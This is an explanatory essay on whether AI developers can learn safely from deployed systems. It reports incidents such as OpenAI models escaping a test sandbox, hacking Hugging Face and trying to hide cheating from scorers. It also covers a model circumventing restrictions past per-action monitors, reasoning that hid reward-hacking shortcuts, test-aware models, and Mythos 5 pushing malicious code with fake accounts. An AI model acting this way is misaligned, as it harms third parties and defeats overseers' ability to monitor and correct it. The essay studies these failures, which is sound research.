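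The limits fail only if science almost always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks the limits need no correction for observer selection, so he would accept them even if science did take that long.

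Other evidence also suggests that humanity's survival was not a fluke. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Observer selection has much less effect on this evidence, because our ability to do science hardly depends on how long other species lasted or on what happened hundreds of millions of years ago.

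### Disasters that leave witnesses

The anthropic shadow, if it exists, hides only disasters that leave no observers, so we can still see smaller ones. If eruptions big enough to kill everyone were common, we would normally expect to find many that killed most people but not all. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* notes that scientists know of few near misses for human extinction, if any.

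The usual candidate for a near-extinction of humans is the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues cite an estimate that it may have left only about a thousand people alive. The evidence for such a collapse has since weakened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and that most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

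Nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. Suppose the Cold War had a 90% chance of ending in a nuclear war that would leave the world with a quarter of the people it would otherwise have today. Counting everyone alive today across all these possible histories, about 69% would live after a nuclear war. We don't live after one, which is some evidence that the risk was lower, even for someone who believes in the anthropic shadow.

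Small disasters are a good guide to fatal ones only when both have the same causes. Geologists can use the number of small craters to estimate how often larger asteroids strike, because the same process produces small and large impacts. The most extreme collider disaster has no smaller version that anyone could survive and study, so researchers can't estimate its likelihood this way.

### Short records and new dangers

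Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits on extinction risk do not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, his lower figure gives a risk of extinction of about 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times the annual risk of 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider almost impossible for natural causes.

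Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the 3/n rule, surviving that long puts an upper limit of about 3.7% a year on the risk of extinction from them. A risk that high would make extinction about 98% likely over the next century. Hardly anyone thinks the danger is that great, but the record is too short to rule it out, so their reasons have to come from knowing how nuclear wars might start and what the weapons could do.

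The record is shortest when a technology is new. Suppose people think the first use of some technology is equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of killing everyone, so the overall risk is 5.5%. They try it and survive. Survival was 99% likely if the risk was low and 90% likely if it was high, so their confidence that it was low should rise only from 50% to about 52%.

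## The case for learning from deployed AI systems

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that developers should release weaker AI systems first, while mistakes do little damage, and use what goes wrong to make stronger systems safer. This is a better argument than pointing to survival of a dangerous technology's first use, which is weak evidence that the next use will be safe.

### Learning while the stakes are low

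OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued for learning from deployed systems in a February 2023 statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It said most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience. It hoped that releasing less powerful systems would avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right" and give people and governments time to adapt and make rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

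The company promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing systems outweighed the benefits, for example because releases helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. It gave no test for deciding when that had happened.

In March 2025 OpenAI linked this policy to its view of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that "discontinuous" world, developers can only practise for the jump by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

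Learning from deployed AI systems works only if lessons from one system apply to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also says some future systems may be too risky for general release. It might then test those systems in secure settings, offer them only to trusted users, or release tools the systems developed instead of the systems themselves.

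Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often, with only small changes each time. He doubts that OpenAI's systems will differ so little from one another. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports Trager's view alongside a sharper complaint from Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI.

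Brundage objected to how OpenAI described GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. The company had held back the full version for months because it feared misuse, and in its 2025 statement it attributed the delay to the old discontinuous view. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, said that view played no part in the decision. He considered GPT-2 an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI had released it in stages and shared lessons at each stage. He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted caution, so developers would keep releasing systems unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

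GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but this does not show that the caution was a mistake. If there had been a 5% chance of serious misuse, a few months of checking would have been reasonable, and GPT-2 would still have turned out harmless 19 times in 20.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend learning from deployed AI systems without assuming that AGI is coming. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They think the risks of AI are too hard to identify before people use it, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience. For them, resilience includes work done before anything goes wrong, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and rules that require companies to report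 harm.

One of their examples is a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed who had sepsis in old records but was no help in predicting new cases.

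Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be slow to trust AI with important tasks because failures are common. A program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road testing only as far as safety allowed. They argue that an AI system will similarly have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them because that was faster, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

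But a system might behave well on minor tasks and badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect it. They also accept that some measures they favour, such as letting anyone download powerful models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

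### What releases have that busts lack

Supporters of iterative deployment and people who defend technology busts both assume that society can recover from the early failures, that people learn from them, and that the next attempt will be similar enough for the lessons to apply.

AI developers have two advantages over investors in a boom, though. They can record what their systems do, including the many times nothing goes wrong, so a developer who keeps good records doesn't have to rely on the failures people happen to remember. And if a new version behaves badly, the developer can usually restore the old one within days, whereas a country that has built too many railways is stuck with them.

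The second advantage exists only while the developer controls the system. If the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep using their copies. Restoring an old version also doesn't help people the new one has already harmed.

The people at risk are also different, because a chatbot's advice can harm someone who does not know that its maker is still learning how it behaves. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

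### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company realised by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

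During training, developers reward a model for good answers, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of trial users had liked it. But people often like flattery, so their approval is poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy directly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the favourable results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

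OpenAI could therefore have learned part of the lesson without releasing the update, by listening to its testers or measuring a fault it already knew about. But the company said it had not fully recognised how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and it could hardly have learned about that change in a laboratory.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release. The episode meets the conditions for an informative failure fairly well, because people noticed the problem quickly and OpenAI found a plausible cause and changed how it would judge the next update.

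Users bore the harm, and a weekend was long enough to expose many of them to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The most serious allegations concern GPT-4o in general, not just the April update. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, according to Carrier Management (2025). OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility for the harm the family alleges, PolitiFact reports. In November 2025 seven more lawsuits accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). A plaintiff's lawyers said OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases over deaths and serious injuries by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam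 Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

OpenAI disputes these allegations. If they are true, restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o removed the worst of the sycophancy but left users with a model that was already dangerous for some of them. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the November lawsuits, says one complaint attacks the strategy of releasing powerful products "and learning from what happens".

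### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Supporters of iterative deployment have a better example in a model that OpenAI first tried out on its own staff. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's safety controls checked one action at a time, so they could approve every step of a plan that was unacceptable as a whole.

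OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

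The replay shows that OpenAI got better at catching problems it already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of problems, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with the known failures in mind. The quiet weeks are also limited evidence, since OpenAI could only count failures that it or its monitor detected.

This trial did little harm, but some of its effects spread outside OpenAI. In one case the model published a result on a public website when it should have shared it only with OpenAI's staff. The company quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the idea in their own work. The result was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken it back.

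OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience does support limited, closely watched use, which Gans recommends, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. It less clearly supports releasing new systems to the public, because OpenAI learned these lessons before public release.

OpenAI had also tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of people and missed the problem, probably in part because it looked mainly at which answers those users preferred. With the long-running model, it looked at what the model did.

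### Which failures become public

The day after publishing that report, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. During internal cybersecurity tests, several of its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI does not identify it as the model in the earlier report.

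Hugging Face announced the break-in first, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company discovered that its own models were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant.

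This incident is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development. The models harmed another company during a test, before anyone had released the model mainly responsible or trusted it with an important job. Delaying a system's release would not prevent this kind of failure.

The published episodes are also a selected sample. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI explained it. The GPT-4o update was already a big story when OpenAI first wrote about it, and Willison (2025), a software developer, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it. So these two cases show what OpenAI publishes when outsiders already know something is wrong. OpenAI reported most of the long-running model's failures by choice, but only after it had fixed them and could present them as a success.

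Suppose a developer discovers 40 failures and fixes 20 of them. If it publishes half of the failures it fixed and a tenth of the others, the public will hear about 12 failures, 10 of them fixed. The developer will seem to have fixed 83% of its failures, when it fixed 50% of those it discovered. Neither figure includes failures that nobody noticed.

Outside records have different gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of things that have gone wrong, relies on news reports. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), that database includes events that nearly caused harm, while recent laws tend to use narrower categories based on harm. A company that reported only what such laws require might leave out many near misses.

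Independent investigators can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face attack, and gave them about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating. A developer who relied on the news reports might have protected the answers but left the scoring system exposed.

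OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation, which covered only 7 to 13 July although the trouble began in May. Its own report also left out the exact instructions it gave the models. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) shows that within days of its first disclosure, the company was under outside pressure to explain itself.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that each release without a disaster makes it harder to insist on stricter standards for the next, as happened at NASA before the Challenger accident. It calls for developers to provide new safety evidence for each generation of more capable systems, instead of relying on the record of earlier ones. It also recommends investigators who can work without a developer's permission, like those who examine American air crashes and publish their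 findings in full.

Barkett and colleagues base this on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, all of which ended in disaster. They acknowledge that their cases show how organisations drift into danger, but not how often that drift leads to failure. To estimate that, they would also need to study organisations that behaved the same way and avoided disaster.

### The argument for early failure

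The episodes at OpenAI seem to show that good safeguards make learning safer. Three philosophers have questioned whether safeguards might instead make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her to climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. The same reasoning applies to AI on four assumptions:

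1. A serious safety failure will happen eventually. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures can be expected to postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Together these imply that we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which reasonable steps lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They do not apply it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

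The third assumption has some support. OpenAI's new safeguards let it restore access to its long-running model. More generally, a company can sell a well-behaved model more easily than an erratic one, and use the money to build a stronger model.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of response. Optimists reject the first assumption because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that doing harm takes much less precision than preventing it. Even if the two balance on average, they add, danger will sometimes be ahead, and one such period could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

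As with any technology that people try repeatedly, failure is almost certain in the long run if the risk levels off above zero, but not if it keeps falling fast enough. The philosophers' point that people are fallible is a reason to expect the risk to level off, but it does not prove that it must.

The second response is mitigation, which accepts that AI will fail but tries to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues support ordinary mitigation, such as developing a medicine for a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that it could cope with an extremely powerful system, for much the same reasons that they doubt prevention could. But they concede that some measures both help prevent failure and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher and give her something to grab as she fell, so they might be worth having.

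They call the third response holism. Holists look beyond the first failure, and some argue that a worse first failure would teach people more. A climber may change her methods after breaking her ankle but not after getting a few bruises. The philosophers answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing for good.

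Another holist example shows a weakness in the argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first disaster kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. If the later disasters will happen anyway, it makes no sense to sacrifice the village to keep the first one small.

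Letting an early failure happen can reduce total harm only if it makes later failures less likely or less severe. With these numbers, losing the village would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of each later attack by more than about half a percentage point. But nobody can predict the political effects of a disaster that precisely, and people might respond in ways that make the next one more likely.

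### Accidents as warning shots

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discusses the hope that an early accident, or "warning shot", would persuade governments to ban research into more powerful AI. In its example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody stops the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned the research in time.

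The three philosophers do not conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing one avoids real harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban. They mainly propose "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use any accident or near accident to win support for a ban. They add that people who favour this may prefer holding companies liable for damage after release to requiring a licence first. This would allow many of the same releases as iterative deployment, but the philosophers want to use failures to persuade people to stop, while OpenAI wants to learn from them so that it can continue safely.

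The philosophers think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. Their precedents include the Hindenburg and Three Mile Island. The Hindenburg is a weak precedent, because aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway. The philosophers also point out that cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

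In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also think the proposal might not work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take control, so there would be no warning shot. And people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would find it hard to campaign convincingly afterwards. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build support for a ban, although they accept that letting this harm happen is also ethically dubious.

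A related objection appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than superintelligence. Governments might then respond to that particular danger, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and do nothing about superintelligence. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticises the hope that a small disaster would easily win public support for people who worry about AI.

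OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident, which AI clearly caused, a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the main model, tightened its controls, and promised to slow the growth of its models' abilities when safeguards could not keep up. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But OpenAI treated the incident mostly as a set of problems to fix before continuing, as Sterri and Skjelbred would have predicted. The incident did limited damage, so a deadlier one might have had a different effect.

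## Where learning from deployed AI systems can fail

OpenAI could repair its controls after the Hugging Face attack because people eventually noticed it. Developers cannot learn from failures that nobody sees, and some fixes for visible failures make the others harder to see.

### Training that hides problems

John Wentworth, who researches how to prevent AI systems from pursuing aims their developers did not intend, argued in 2022 that training a system to stop making visible mistakes can leave it with hidden ones. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix a few bugs, but they also make the program fail without reporting errors, because that is easier. The dashboard then shows fewer errors even though customers are no better off.

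Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works like this bonus. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. This removes faults that the raters notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they tend to overlook, since those get high ratings too. This can happen even if the model is not clever or deceitful, as long as the raters keep making the same mistakes.

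Trial and error also fails when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works, and its owner publishes the plans without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not have revealed that risk. An AI system could warn the owner, who might not know enough to tell a true warning from a false one.

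Companies routinely reward employees for hiding problems, and Wentworth argues that society has survived this because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone, however badly an organisation was run. One reader suggested instead that badly run organisations usually lose customers or elections before they threaten anyone else, and their members move to better ones. That protection would be weaker if one AI system did the work of many organisations.

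A critic objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. The critic argued that RLHF fixes some faults and hides others, so it might be enough if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible faults anyway because customers complain about them, so safety researchers should work on the rest. This is a good reason to study hidden faults. But he also thinks trial and error is almost certain to fail for AGI, and his examples show how it can fail without showing how often it does.

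The GPT-4o update fits half of his argument. Users rated flattering responses more highly, as he would expect, but they also noticed the flattery within a weekend.

Google has since measured the effect by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One such sign is a plan to take a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was also affecting what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

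| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved, but the shortcuts seem to have become more common. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46.

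Reasoning that mentioned no shortcut also became weaker evidence of honest work during training. Assuming the model mentioned shortcuts only when it took them, such reasoning was at first about 9 times as likely when the model worked honestly as when it took a shortcut. By the end of training, it was less than 3 times as likely.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning remained useful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

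Developers might avoid the problem by finding what in the training encourages shortcuts and removing it, instead of penalising the signs of shortcuts. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) proposed a way to measure which pressures during training make a bad trait more common.

### Models that recognise a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

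Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 96% of tests. Only about 40 of a thousand tests can then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If none of the thousand tests finds a failure, the 3/n rule seems to put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the 40 informative tests only put it below about 7%.

This is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test without behaving differently. It might also suspect tests just as often in ordinary use, in which case the tests would be a fair guide. To judge how misleading the tests are, we would need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how that suspicion changes its behavior.

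Anthropic has published results from its own audits, in which a reviewer examined signals inside each model and scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to link this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

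A model can behave very badly while suspecting that it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no harm resulted.

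Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results with other companies' models.

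A developer might want to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this, and the original incident supports them, because the model also thought no real people were involved then, and it was wrong.

### Failures in unread records

Even when a system records everything it does, somebody has to find the failures in the records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

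Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search is reassuring, but less so than you might expect from its size. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it began the search. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. An incident of a different kind might be harder to find.

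### The first critical try

Developers who see every failure still have to apply what they learn to more powerful systems. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they can gather plenty of information from systems too weak to kill everyone, but must then succeed on the first critical try, which is the first time they use a system that could kill everyone if it is misaligned. They could not learn from a failure on that try because nobody would survive it.

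Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2026 because he thought critics kept misreading it, and he suggested calling it the irretrievability problem. One of his examples is Viking 1, which engineers lost when they damaged the channel they needed to repair it. He also uses another American spacecraft and a French line of forts.

NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators think that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past valves during the flight, mixed in the pipes and reacted violently as the spacecraft prepared to enter orbit.

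NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well. It could test parts in a vacuum, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that even very good preparation can miss the one difference that matters. He thinks AI developers understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its spacecraft, and that the change from systems that cannot overpower humanity to systems that can is larger than the change from a test chamber to space.

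France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, after careful study of the First World War. The line was weaker near the Ardennes forest because the generals expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, and France fell within weeks. French soldiers had many chances to learn during the invasion, but France could not go back and plan its defences again.

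Some readers disputed this history, saying the forts were meant to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the main French army could meet it. On this view, the forts worked as intended and the plan for the rest of the front failed. This makes little difference to Yudkowsky's argument, since the French still had only one try at the plan as a whole.

Like Sterri and Skjelbred, he thinks a system may behave well only while it knows it is too weak to defeat humanity. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they haven't changed.

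Yudkowsky picked his examples for how they turned out, which is also the weakness of the usual stories about technology booms. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, succeeded. One reader pointed out that both sides in a war may get only one try, and one of them often wins. Yudkowsky would reply that serious engineers succeed partly by refusing projects they don't understand well enough, and that nobody yet understands AI well enough to attempt superintelligence.

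### How much carries over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, agreed in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot, for example by creating small cases of misalignment and studying them. He conceded that a company can build AGI without having solved alignment, since nothing forces it to stop. He therefore thinks the lack of a second chance makes alignment much harder for institutions, but not so much harder as a scientific problem.

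The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2024 that having only one try is not frightening by itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes succeed at very complicated tasks on the first try, such as the Moon landing, because they have practised on easier tasks that are similar enough. He thinks the main question is whether people can practise this way with AI, especially if the systems are trying to mislead them.

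He also asks whether a critical try has to happen. People could try to prevent any single system from ever becoming able to take over the world. Preventing several systems from being able to do so together would be harder, because people may need some AI systems to guard against others. Even systems that never cooperate could be dangerous if many seized power at about the same time, for instance during a war that had weakened everyone's defences. If they did so one by one over many years, people would have more time to stop each one and repair the damage.

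In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 restatement, some readers thought that he and his critics disagreed mainly about degree. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and answers that selling paintings brings in money. Yudkowsky says he never wanted people to rely on pure theory or ignore experiments. Christiano and Carlsmith accept that nobody can learn from a terminal failure. The remaining question is how much the lessons from weaker systems reduce the risk from the first system that could cause such a failure.

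Suppose that developers who learned nothing beforehand would have a 50% chance of a terminal failure on the first critical try. If lessons from weaker systems remove a fraction t of this risk, then

remaining risk = 0.5 × (1 − t)

If the original risk is 50% and lessons from deployed systems remove a fraction t of it, the remaining risk is 25% when t is 0.5 and 5% when t is 0.9. Reducing it to 1% would require a t of 0.98. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that t is above zero, but Yudkowsky thinks it will be far too low, while Christiano is more hopeful. Nobody has measured it. One reader complained that the Mars Observer and the Maginot Line show that such problems can be hard, but give no way to estimate t for AI.

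Some evidence suggests that weaker systems can teach developers a lot. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, argued that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to practise. Mythos 5's fake accounts seem to be an example, since AISI found them and could study what led to them. But the Google and AISI findings suggest that good evidence may become harder to get as models improve.

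Developers can test how well lessons carry over between existing models by predicting what a new model will do wrong and then checking the prediction. OpenAI's long-running model is a discouraging case, because tests designed around earlier models missed its habit of looking for ways around restrictions. OpenAI could recover from that mistake. Developers cannot run the same kind of check in advance for the step from a system too weak to take over to one that could.

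Not every misaligned system would try to seize power. A powerful system that was merely careless or cheated on its tasks might do serious damage but still leave people able to correct it. If a system had a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned system had a 10% chance of trying to take over, the risk of an attempt would be 2%. So the kinds of misalignment that training produces matter as well as how often it produces them.

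Getting through the first critical try would not end the danger either, because others would follow. One reader noted that the risk could fall with each try and still not fall fast enough. Suppose the nth critical try has a 10%/n chance of failure, so the first has a 10% chance, the second 5% and the third 3.3%. People would then have a 74% chance of getting through the first ten tries and a 47% chance of getting through the first thousand, and the chance of getting through them all would approach zero as the tries continued.

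The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports releasing today's systems, with precautions, to learn from them. He worries that greater AI ability could suddenly make safety methods stop working and failures more dangerous at the same time. He therefore thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop".

### Safe or merely weak

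Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

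If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of what a more capable model would do. Suppose a company's training method is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Models trained with a sound method never cause a catastrophe. With a flawed method, each weak model has a 0.1% chance of causing one, because it could hardly do so even if it tried, and a strong model has a 20% chance. The risk from the first strong model is then 10% before any release, and still 9.95% after ten weak models have caused no catastrophe.

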